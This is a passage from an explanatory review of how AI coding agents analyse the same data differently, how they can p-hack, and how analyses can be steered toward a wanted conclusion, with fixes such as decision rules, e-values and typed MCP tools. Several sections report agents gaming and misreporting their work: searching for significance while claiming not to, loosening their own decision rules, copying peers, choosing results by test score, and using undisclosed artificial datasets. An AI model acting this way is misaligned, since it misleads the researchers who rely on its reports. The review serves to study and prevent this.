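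The changes of sign are therefore less alarming than they sound, since a slope near zero can easily come out positive or negative. The few significant results matter more, because a user who ran the analysis only once and got one of them could report a relationship that most other runs did not find. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at all the results. They tested only one task, and the human analysis of it found no significant relationship, so the study cannot show how often repeated runs would miss a real one.

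### 150 agents and one market

Gao and Xiao ran a similar test with agents that could explore the data and correct their own code. Their pilot study used 150 copies of Claude Code, 100 with the Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 with Opus 4.6. Each received about 7 billion rows of data, covering ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. The agents worked in isolation because some had found and copied other agents' results in trial runs. The experiment cost $1,558.

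The agents had to estimate how six features of the market changed per year between 2015 and 2024. Gao and Xiao measured disagreement with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, which a few extreme results hardly affect.

Estimates of the trend in trading volume varied the most. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and typically found growth of 6.1 percent a year. The other 60 counted shares and typically found a fall of 4.6 percent. Across all 150 estimates, the lower quartile was a share estimate (−4.60) and the upper quartile was a dollar estimate (6.09), so the interquartile range was 10.69 percentage points a year. It was 0.25 points among the dollar estimates and 0.11 among the share estimates.

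Both groups could be right about what they measured. The fund's price roughly doubled over the period, so people could trade fewer shares for more money. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a user who saw only one of them could not have detected the disagreement from its p-value.

R² measures a choice's influence as the share of variance in the estimates that it explains. The total variation is the sum of the estimates' squared distances from the overall mean. The within-group variation is the same sum, but with distances measured from the mean of the estimates that share the same choice. R² is 1 minus the within-group variation divided by the total variation. In an invented example with two dollar estimates of 6.0 and 6.2 and two share estimates of −4.5 and −4.7, the total variation is about 114.5 and the within-group variation is 0.04, so the choice of measure explains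 more than 99.9 percent of the variance. In the pilot, the choice of measure explained 95 percent.

The table gives the interquartile range for each question at three stages, along with the choice that explained most of the initial variance. The figures come from Gao and Xiao's two accounts of the pilot. The earlier account, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), is more detailed.

| Question | Working alone | After AI reviews | After seeing top reports | Most influential choice (R²) |
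|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 | Signed or absolute values (17%) |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | Logarithms or original units (88%) |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 | How to weight trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | Logarithms or original units (21%) |
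| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 | Which measure (62%) |

Agents agreed most when the instructions defined the quantity. For example, the instructions defined the quoted spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed.

How to measure market efficiency was much less clear. If prices follow a random walk, successive price changes are uncorrelated, so many agents tracked that correlation over time. If it goes from −0.05 to −0.10, an agent that keeps the sign reports a fall, while one that takes the absolute value reports a rise. In the pilot, this choice moved the median estimate from −0.6 to +1.6 percent a year.

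The choice of measure also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used correlations between successive price changes, whereas every Opus agent used the variance ratio. A lab that switched from one model to the other could therefore get a different answer from the same prompt and data.

### Why reviews did not help and examples did

In the second stage, two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, criticised each report in writing, and the agent revised its work. The spread hardly changed on any question, although 42 percent of agents changed a measure and 44 percent moved an estimate by more than half a point a year. The reviews raised different problems for different reports, so the changes had no common direction. On trading volume, 41 percent of agents moved towards the overall median and 40 percent moved away from it.

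Feedback over four stages reduced the spread among the human finance teams by 47 percent. Gao and Xiao warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the data and most of the questions differed and the human experiment had an extra stage.

In the third stage, every agent saw the five reports that the AI reviewers rated highest. Four of the five used the same measure of price impact. Of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative, 58 switched, and the spread fell from 10.34 to 2.09 points.

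The results for trading volume suggest that the agents were copying the top reports. Two of these reports measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, the agents should have moved mainly in one direction.

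Copying made the estimates within each group almost identical, with ranges of 0.007 points for dollars and 0.001 for shares, but the overall range stayed at 10.69 because both groups remained large. Gao and Xiao's headline reduction of 80 to 99 percent applies only within groups that converged. Across all agents, the spread fell on three questions, stayed the same on one and rose on two. It more than doubled for market efficiency, where many agents adopted the variance ratio from the top reports but disagreed about whether to keep its sign.

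The AI reviewers that selected the examples may also have biased the choice, since an Opus reviewer might favour the methods that Opus agents use. Gao and Xiao did not test for this.

### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

How much agents agree on a measure can depend on which company made the model. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents running OpenAI models, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. The interquartile range of their estimates was 1.69 points, compared with 10.69 in the original runs. Someone using only these agents would conclude that volume had clearly fallen, while someone using only Opus agents, 80 percent of which measured volume in dollars, would usually conclude that it had risen.

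Agreement among analysts is strong evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each of five analysts has a 20 percent chance of making a certain mistake. All five would make it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032) if their errors were independent, but once in five cases if they always behaved alike. Copies of one model are closer to always behaving alike, as the repeated injection-count error in the eye study suggests.

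All 150 agents also failed to check how accurately they had classified trades as started by a buyer or a seller. They had to infer this, and the usual method performs poorly for a fund that trades as fast as SPY. Estimates of price impact and the realised spread depend on this classification.

AI agents can agree with one another more closely than human analysts do and still reach a different answer, which Huang and colleagues call "precision without alignment". They gave the task of the 164 finance teams to AI agents, which produced 158 sets of results. The agents never removed or limited extreme values, whereas about a third of the human teams did so on the two questions for which the researchers give a breakdown. When the researchers matched every analysis to a fixed grid of main choices, the AI estimates had a much narrower spread than the human ones, with an interquartile range of zero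 on two questions. On market efficiency, the AI median was a rise of 3.5 percent a year, while the human median was a fall of 4.8 percent.

In the estimates that the agents and teams actually reported, the AI spread was narrower than the teams' on three questions, equal on one and wider on two. The medians for market efficiency were much closer, at −0.2 and −1.1 percent.

When the human teams and AI agents differ, the humans are sometimes wrong. Many human teams averaged relative changes over short periods and scaled them up to a year, which biases the result downwards and in extreme cases gave declines of more than 100,000 percent. The AI agents avoided this method. Menkveld (2026), in a blog post also titled *AI "Errors"*, calls the difference a "benevolent" AI error and accepts that treating human results as the gold standard is debatable. Human majorities can also be wrong. When 38 teams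 analysed the same near-infrared brain recordings, most rejected some hypotheses that the organisers expected to be true, according to *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*.

Gao and Xiao argue that developers should not train disagreement out of models meant for research, because it shows where a question needs a better definition. Before a study, a researcher could run many agents, see that some measure in dollars and others in shares, and decide which measure the question calls for. This use of disagreement seems sound, and it led Gao and Xiao to a method for testing the robustness of published papers.

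They also suggest that the spread among agents is a plausible lower bound on the spread among human analysts. That is harder to accept because, in the other finance experiment, the AI agents' results varied more than the human teams' on two of six questions. Agents can also miss whole approaches. None of the 150 agents used relative changes, the method chosen by 58 percent of the human finance teams, although the wording of the instructions may have discouraged the agents from using it.

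## How prompts and repeated testing can produce a wanted conclusion

When repeated runs on the same data disagree, someone who wants a particular answer can rerun the agent until it gives that answer. Each run may be a defensible analysis with working code, but reporting only one gives a false impression. An agent can create the same false impression within a single run by trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking one.

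### The arithmetic of repeated tests

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. When no effect exists, a correct test still crosses that line 5 percent of the time. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist has a 0.95²⁰ chance, about 36 percent, of finding nothing significant. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

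1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64,

or 64 percent. Fourteen tests are enough to make a false positive more likely than not, and with 100 tests the chance is above 99 percent.

Tests on one dataset are rarely independent. Two regressions that differ by a single control variable usually agree, so the chance of at least one false positive among 20 variants of an analysis is lower than the 64 percent expected from independent tests, though still higher than the 5 percent expected from a single test.

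P-hacking means trying analyses until one is significant and then reporting only that one. People did it long before language models existed, but agents make it much cheaper. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents cost about $10 each, so 20 attempts at a similar analysis would cost around $200. If the other attempts go unreported, a reader who sees a p-value of 0.03 cannot tell whether it came from the only test or from the best of 20.

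### Agents that search without instructions to cheat

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four recent agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result 54 to 98 percent of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88 percent. An analyst who ran independent tests and reported the best one would need about 15 tests to match Claude Opus 5.5's rate and about 41 to match GPT-6.1 Sol's.

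That prompt encourages a search, but much milder selection can also inflate an agent's results. Gunsilius and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. If p is 0.05, it picks that analysis 95 percent of the time, and if p is 0.80, 20 percent of the time. When there is no real effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports the first analysis in half of all datasets. In 4.875 percent of all datasets, it reports the first analysis with a p-value below 0.05. False positives therefore make up 4.875/50, or 9.75 percent, of its reports of that analysis, almost twice the test's nominal 5 percent.

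The same pattern appeared with real data. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same specification every time. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it did not search for significance is therefore poor evidence.

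### What the user asks for

A user can also push the agent towards an answer. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how far this works in 4,946 runs with four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets:

- the football records from the red-card experiment,
- a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and
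- US election surveys, used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology.

The instructions specified which quantity to estimate for each hypothesis, such as the difference in the probability of a red card. So the agents could not disagree about what to measure, as Gao and Xiao's agents did when some counted dollars and others counted shares.

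The researchers wrote five versions of the general instructions, which they call personas. One was neutral. A sceptical version told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false, and an enthusiastic one told it that the hypothesis was true and that a manuscript depended on the analysis. The confirmation-seeking version described the job as a stress test. It told the agent to search exhaustively through specifications and to present the defensible one that best supported the hypothesis as the main result. The strongest version added, in capital letters, that maximising the evidence was the primary goal, and told the agent not to mention the stress test in its report. The last two versions still prohibited inventing data.

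A separate auditor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and acting as a journal reviewer, read the full record of each run. It passed 67 percent of the runs overall. It rejected 21 to 23 percent of runs with the neutral, sceptical and enthusiastic instructions, but 53 percent of the confirmation-seeking runs and 57 percent of the runs with the strongest version.

The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher with the strongest version than with the sceptical one on the election surveys, and 66 points higher on the programming trial. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, so some steered analyses looked sound to a reviewer with access to every step. Results differed only modestly between the sceptical and enthusiastic versions.

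A determined user can produce the 66-point gap, but ordinary requests would probably produce a smaller one. The confirmation-seeking prompt is long and combines many instructions, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. One instruction is to use one-sided tests, which halve the p-value of any effect in the predicted direction. Bertran and colleagues also cite a working paper by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, as evidence that models can tailor an analysis to a researcher's apparent preferences.

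Allen and Peterson (2026) report in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that a few words in a prompt can be enough to produce a wanted conclusion. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged, and gave the data to 14 models. Prices rose gradually by 7 to 10 percent in three departments of the merged hospitals and did not respond to the merger in the other three. One prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". The others began "I want to show that", followed by a claim that hospitals did or did not raise prices.

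Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models with the neutral prompt, but their estimates fell sharply when the user wanted to show no increase. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model familiar with more methods has more ways to reach the answer the user wants. These data offer several ways to reach a lower estimate. For example, the average increase across departments was 4.17 percent by the end of the period, but a correctly specified regression that pools all departments and months gives only 1.8 percent.

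The size of the shift is harder to interpret, because Allen and Peterson recorded every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model computed 1.8 percent and then concluded that there was no effect, its result would be recorded as zero, although only its interpretation had changed.

### Estimates and verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question that 73 human teams had already worked on. Claude Code, with the Opus 4.7 model, and Codex, with GPT-5.5, each did 20 runs per prompt. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 regressions per run and Codex produced 18. Each run ended with a written verdict, which the researchers recorded separately from the estimates.

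A confirmatory prompt told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the hypothesis, which predicts negative and significant estimates. The table shows the average share of such estimates in a run and the number of runs whose verdict supported the hypothesis.

| Agent | Estimates, neutral | Estimates, confirmatory | Verdicts, neutral | Verdicts, confirmatory |
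|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18.7% | 26.0% | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 23.4% | 24.7% | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code went from 10 to 90 percent support, while its estimates changed little. The rise from 18.7 to 26.0 percent could be due to chance with 20 runs, though a small real change is possible. Codex changed little on either measure.

Another prompt described the analyst as someone who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws, but it didn't tell the agents to select anything. Supportive verdicts rose only from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, and the average estimates barely changed. This fits the small difference that Bertran and colleagues found between sceptical and enthusiastic instructions. Gunsilius and colleagues report that the latest models also appear to resist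 steering by persona, although they still searched for significance when asked for a compelling finding.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's new verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support, such as at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. Eleven of the 20 neutral plans had one, compared with eight of the 20 confirmatory plans. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule ended with a verdict of support.

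The reported counts suggest that omitting a rule is only part of the explanation, and that writing one down did little good when the agent could ignore it. Of the 20 confirmatory runs, 12 had no rule and eight had one. Eighteen runs supported the hypothesis, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported it. Some confirmatory runs loosened the rule. One used a lenient count of coefficients instead of the test that its own main specification required, and another relaxed its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. Only two of the 20 confirmatory conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt.

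Bertran and colleagues, by contrast, did find bias in the numbers, with confirmation-seeking agents reporting lower p-values on the football and programming data. Much of the difference between the studies may come from what the researchers collected. Bertran and colleagues analysed one main estimate per run, which the agent had chosen after its search, while Alizadeh and colleagues collected all the regressions. A neutral Claude Code run already contained about ten negative and significant estimates, so the agent in a confirmatory run could find support without calculating anything new. If the agent had reported only its preferred estimate from each run, the same selection would have looked like a change in the estimates.

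Someone checking an agent's work therefore needs to see all of the estimates and the reasoning that led from them to the verdict. It is unclear how far the Claude Code result generalizes, because it comes from one question and the other agent did not show the same result.

Agents can also give a wanted answer when no valid answer exists. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes reproduction tasks in which the data or code was missing and the correct response was to report that. With confirmatory prompts, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100 to 70 percent and Codex's from 90 to 60 percent. Accuracy across all tasks did not fall, so an overall score would have hidden the problem.

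### Best-run reporting and undisclosed data

Some systems select favourable results without pressure from the user. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. The researchers invented a task of classifying strings of coloured shapes so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

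Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model on training data, compare versions on validation data and use the test data once, at the end. Picking the version with the best test score inflates that score, for the same reason that reporting only the lowest of 20 p-values is misleading. In both systems, the component that decides which experiment to report had access to the test scores.

To find out whether the selectors used test scores, Luo and colleagues took five experiments whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking, then reversed the test scores and left the others unchanged. A sound selector would have picked the same experiment both times. The selectors in both systems systematically favoured high test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak.

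The team also flipped 30 percent of the labels in some of the test data, which should limit even a perfect method to about 70 percent accuracy. Agent Laboratory once reported 71 percent, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. In another run it generated an artificial dataset to save time. Neither run's paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 also cut down or replaced the data in several runs, sometimes without saying so in the paper. It also favoured easy benchmarks. When it could see the best previous score on each benchmark, it made 47 percent of its choices from the easiest fifth, compared with 18 percent when it could not.

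Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately chose flattering measures of accuracy. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports a conference talk in which Shah said more bluntly that the agents had fabricated results when experiments went badly and had hidden all but the best of several runs. "Fabricated" is stronger than the preprint's main findings support, since they describe undisclosed artificial datasets. Developers of both systems responded that people should not publish the output unchecked. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so these faults may now be more or less common, but a newer model would not fix a selector that receives the test scores.

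Such faults are hard to detect from a finished paper alone. A language model checking for them was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as chance, when it had only the paper, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code.

### Reporting every attempt

Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing all the runs and prompts for any analysis by an agent. This would remove the main advantage of selective reporting, because readers could see whether a result was typical or an outlier, provided the researcher had not deleted runs first.

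Summarising the runs is harder. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) describes asking Claude Code to reanalyse one of her papers in many ways. It finished quickly and reported the share of specifications, or versions of the analysis, that gave significant results. Jessica objects that this share is not a probability, because specifications are not random draws from anything. If 5 of 10 specifications are significant and the agent adds ten near-copies of one of those five, the share rises from 50 to 75 percent with no new evidence.

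### Fixing the decision rule in advance

A researcher can avoid the problem by settling the analysis plan before the agent sees the data. The plan has to specify the outcome, the exclusions, the main test and the results that would count as support. The 5 percent error rate then applies again, because the data cannot influence which test the agent reports.

The wording of the rule affects its false-positive rate. Suppose the hypothesis predicts a negative effect, and each of two independent coefficients has a 2.5 percent chance of being negative and significant by luck. A rule that accepts either coefficient, instead of requiring a particular one, raises the false-positive rate from 2.5 percent to 1 − 0.975², or 4.9 percent. Codex used either-or rules in five of its 20 confirmatory runs and in one neutral run.

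The agent must also be unable to change the rule later. The Claude Code results suggest that it is safer for the researcher to write the rule and a separate script to apply it. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that full specification removes much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. One compromise is to split the data, let the agent explore one part, and then test its chosen hypothesis once on the other. This reduces the sample for each step and works only if the agent cannot access the second part while exploring.

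### Correcting for many hypotheses

When an agent tests many separate hypotheses, a researcher can require stronger evidence for each one as the number of tests grows. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5 percent, but it misses many real effects.

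The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results the researcher accepts. To keep it at 5 percent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The researcher finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and all those ranked before it.

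Suppose an agent reports ten tests. The table shows the six smallest p-values (the numbers are invented), and the other four are above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Limit with 10 tests | Limit with 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.00625 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.0075 |

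Without a correction, all six would count as discoveries. With ten tests, the procedure accepts the first four, and Bonferroni accepts two. If the agent actually ran 40 tests and left out 30 with p-values above 0.05, the correct limits are those in the last column, and only the first result is accepted.

The correction therefore depends on an accurate count of the tests. Agents sometimes apply a correction themselves, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not restore the intended error rate, because the agent also used the data to choose which tests to count. A count from the execution log would be more reliable than the agent's own. The standard procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. It suits a list of different hypotheses better than 50 versions of one regression, which mostly repeat the same evidence about a single claim.

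### Testing one claim step by step

An agent investigating one claim often decides after each test whether to run another. Ordinary p-values do not account for this. Someone who checks a growing dataset at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 has a false-positive rate of about 14 percent.

E-values let the analyst stop testing at any time. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the claim that no effect exists. If that claim is true, the bet pays back at most one dollar on average. The analyst puts all the winnings into the next bet, so the e-values multiply. If no effect exists, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however many bets the analyst makes. Stopping and reporting an effect only when the total reaches 20 dollars therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5 percent.

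One standard formula converts a p-value into an e-value of 1/(2√p). If four experiments give p-values of 0.04, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0625, their e-values are 2.5, 1, 5 and 2. The running product is 2.5, 2.5, 12.5 and then 25, so the analyst can stop after the fourth experiment, when it passes the threshold of 20. A weak enough result reduces the product, since a p-value of 0.64 gives an e-value of 0.625. Being able to stop this way means a stricter standard for any single test, which would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20 alone.

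*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents POPPER, an agent system built around this method. One agent predicts something that should be true if the main hypothesis is true and designs an experiment that could refute that prediction. Another agent runs the experiment and obtains a p-value. POPPER combines the evidence using e-values and decides whether to continue. Its name recalls the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories rather than collect examples that fit them.

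A poorly chosen experiment can give a positive result even when the main hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that impatience raises BMI. An agent could test whether people who draw down their savings weigh more, but poverty could produce the same pattern even if impatience had no effect. Rejecting "no relationship" would then be weak evidence that impatience matters. Comparing people with the same income is a harder test, because the weight difference should disappear if income explains it. The error guarantee for the main hypothesis holds only if each smaller prediction would fail when the main hypothesis is false.

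The p-values must also be valid. An agent breaks the guarantee if it tries ten regressions within one experiment and reports only the best, or if it drops failed experiments from the total. Reusing the same records is risky too, because the agent may design the next experiment around a chance pattern it has already seen.

### Replaying the agent

These methods are hard to apply after an open-ended search in which nobody knows how many analyses the agent considered. Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring the agent's selectiveness directly. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's final script on each. They split the samples into two groups by whether the script gives a p-value at least as small as the original. Then they restart the agent with the same prompt on samples from both groups and record how often it chooses the same analysis.

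Suppose the original p-value was 0.03, and the agent chooses the analysis again in 60 percent of the favourable samples but only 20 percent of the others (the numbers are invented). The corrected p-value is

(0.03 × 0.6) / (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.2) = 0.085,

which is no longer significant. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03. In simulations, the correction brought the high false-positive rates down to nearly 5 percent.

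The method needs many agent runs, and it assumes that the agent selects analyses much the same way on smaller samples as on the full data. The chosen analysis must also come up regularly, which is unlikely after a request such as "find me something interesting". The rows, or groups of rows such as all the records of one person, must be independent, which excludes time series such as share prices. The user must choose the prompt without looking at the data, because the replay cannot reproduce a person rewording the question until the answer improved.

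The correction also assumes that the agent's code does what the agent reports. If the script treats the missing-value code 999,996 as an income, the correction will account for how the agent chose the analysis but will not remove those values.

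## Calling fixed tools instead of writing new code

An agent that writes its own script can fail to remove a missing-value code such as 999,996. A developer can instead build a tool that will not run until the agent lists the codes to remove. Majumder and colleagues meant this kind of function when they called for "fail-proof tool integration". People write and test the analysis once, and the model chooses only which tool to run and its settings.

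### From schema to result

A schema is a machine-readable list of the arguments a tool accepts, with their names, types and allowed values. The table shows an invented schema for a tool called `compare_groups`, which could test whether people who draw down their savings have a higher BMI.

| Argument | Type | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| `outcome` | text | the name of a numeric column |
| `group` | text | the name of a column with two values |
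| `test` | text | "welch" or "rank_sum" |
| `missing_codes` | list of numbers | any numbers, but the call must include the list |

A run with this tool goes as follows:

1. The agent's software adds the schema and a short description of the tool to the model's input, along with the user's question.
2. The model chooses the tool and fills in the arguments, for example BMI as the outcome, DISSAVED as the group, "welch" as the test and −1 as the only missing-value code.
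3. The software compares the call with the schema. If the model wrote "t-test" or left out the missing-value codes, the software rejects the call and returns an error message, and no analysis runs.
4. If the call is valid, the tool removes the listed codes, runs the chosen test and returns the result.

Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, call this a typed tool and write its result as

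R = T(D, x),

where D is the dataset, x the arguments, T the tool's fixed procedure and R the result. Since T contains no random step, equal arguments on the same data give equal results: if x₁ = x₂, then T(D, x₁) = T(D, x₂).

In the earlier example with ten people, one of whom refused to be weighed, a call that lists −1 as a missing-value code always gives a difference of 3.5 BMI points. A call with an empty list is also valid and always gives −2.2. If the model lists −1 in nine runs out of ten, the result is 3.5 nine times and −2.2 once. All the remaining variation comes from the choice of tool and arguments, so a user can find its cause by comparing two short lists of tools and arguments instead of two scripts.

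The equation also holds only if the software around the tool stays the same. Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* that an analysis is fully repeatable only if every software package is kept at a fixed version and any method that uses random numbers starts from a fixed seed. They also stress that a schema check cannot show whether an analysis is scientifically appropriate. For example, an agent that confuses visit dates with diagnosis dates would pass the check.

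Much of the disagreement between runs can arise before the agent calls a tool. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, an agent wrote 30 research plans from the same instructions. The plans shared a core of candidate models and steps, and nearly all included some method for optimisation and for measuring uncertainty, but the algorithms they named varied. If a set of tools offers all of those algorithms, the agent still has to choose among them.

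### The Model Context Protocol

Many scientific tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to Granados (2026) in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. A developer who follows the standard can write a tool once, and agents built on different companies' models can then call it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, describes an exchange between a server, which offers the tools, and a client, the application that runs the model. The client asks for a list of tools, and the server returns each one's name, description and input schema. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which must validate them. If a value is out of range, the server returns an error message, which the client should pass to the model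 so that it can correct the call.

A corrected call may still be wrong, because a model that learns it forgot the missing-value codes can satisfy the schema by sending an empty list. The July 2026 version of the protocol provides a safer option by letting a tool pause a call and prompt the user for a missing value or a confirmation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Another change to the protocol lets schemas state alternatives, so a developer could require either a list of codes or the name of a file that contains them.

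The same version removes the server's built-in memory of a session. A tool that has to keep track of something, such as a loaded dataset, instead returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. This should make it easier to see afterwards which data each call used.

MCP standardises the request to a tool, but the developer decides what the tool does with it. For example, a tool can have a valid schema with a single text argument and run any Python code the model sends. Analyses run through such a tool would vary just as much as if the agent had run the code without MCP.

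### FORTHought

Adamidis and colleagues, at the University of Crete and the Greek research centre FORTH, used MCP to build FORTHought, a platform that eleven researchers used over about six months. Its best-documented tool analyses photoluminescence, the light that a material emits after absorbing other light. A doctoral student measured a thin semiconductor film at 21 levels of excitation power and wanted to know how the brightness of its emission peak grows with power. The analysis fits the equation

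I = aPᵇ,

where I is the peak intensity, P is the power, and a and b are constants to estimate. If b is 1, doubling the power doubles the intensity. If b is 0.9, doubling the power multiplies the intensity by about 1.87.

An early version of the tool ran but did not follow the student's method. The developers therefore asked her thirty questions over two sessions, and seven of the answers contradicted what they had built. Their appendix prints eight of the questions, including these seven on which the tool and the student differed:

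| Decision | Early version of the tool | The student's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the fitted peak | Lorentzian curve | Voigt curve, which combines Lorentzian and Gaussian shapes |
| Part of the spectrum to fit | Same window at every power | Wider at high power, narrower at low power |
| Minimum fit quality (R²) | 0.95 | About 0.90, by eye |
| Peak intensity | Area under the fitted curve | Height of the peak |
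| Power law | One fit | Two fits, split near 10 microwatts |
| Outliers | Removed | Kept |
| Starting values for each fit | Taken from the previous power level | Chosen afresh |

The developers changed the tool on the first six points. They kept their own starting values, which helped the fitting algorithm find a solution, but made sure these did not affect the result. The student had developed her routine over four years and had not documented any of these details, so no model could have looked them up. Some were hard to turn into a rule. For example, the developers set the minimum R² at 0.85, lower than the figure she gave, to match what she accepted by eye.

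The finished tool has 22 functions and gives exponents within 0.02 of the student's manual results. An analysis that took her about two weeks now takes minutes. The tool runs on the laboratory's workstation because the raw files open only in licensed software there, and the institution does not allow researchers to upload them.

To test reproducibility, the team exported one dataset to a plain table and gave it to FORTHought and three commercial chatbots. Every platform got the same prompt, which asked for a fit at each power level, the intensity and position of each peak, and a power-law fit. The team ran each platform four times.

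| | FORTHought | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Exponent b | 1.025 | 0.899 to 1.000 | 1.001 to 1.025 | about 0.24 (invalid) |
| Standard deviation of b | 0.000 | 0.041 | 0.010 | – |
| Spread in peak intensity | under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | – |
| Average time per run | 34 s | 4 min 21 s | 5 min 15 s | 1 min 50 s |

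GPT-5.5 found one peak in the first run and two in the others, and it subtracted the background in several ways across runs. Claude always found one peak but never fitted the same part of the spectrum twice, and in most runs it chose the wrong feature. Gemini missed a necessary unit conversion in every run. FORTHought's results differed only by rounding. Two of its output files were identical, and a third differed by one digit in the fifth decimal place of one coefficient.

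### What the FORTHought comparison can establish

FORTHought's tool contained the student's procedure, while the chatbots had only a short request in plain language. A fairer test would have given the chatbots her thirty answers as written instructions, or had them save one script and rerun it. The instructions would probably have helped but not solved the problem. In the eye study, the agent kept adding the injection count even when a detailed plan excluded it.

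Claude's exponents differed by at most 0.024, less than the ±0.027 uncertainty in the tool's own fit, even though Claude had usually fitted the wrong feature. Adamidis and colleagues still counted all four of its runs as valid. A user who looked only at the exponent would have thought Claude was both consistent and correct.

Four runs were enough to show that GPT-5.5 was inconsistent, but they are too few to show that a model will always call the tool the same way. A model that departed from its usual arguments in 30 percent of runs would still use them in all four runs 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). The team also used only one dataset, from the same workflow on which it had developed the tool. It compared whole platforms and did not try different models with the same tool, so it did not directly test the title's claim that the tool matters rather than the model. Adamidis and colleagues acknowledge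 the narrow scope and do not claim that generated code can never be reproducible.

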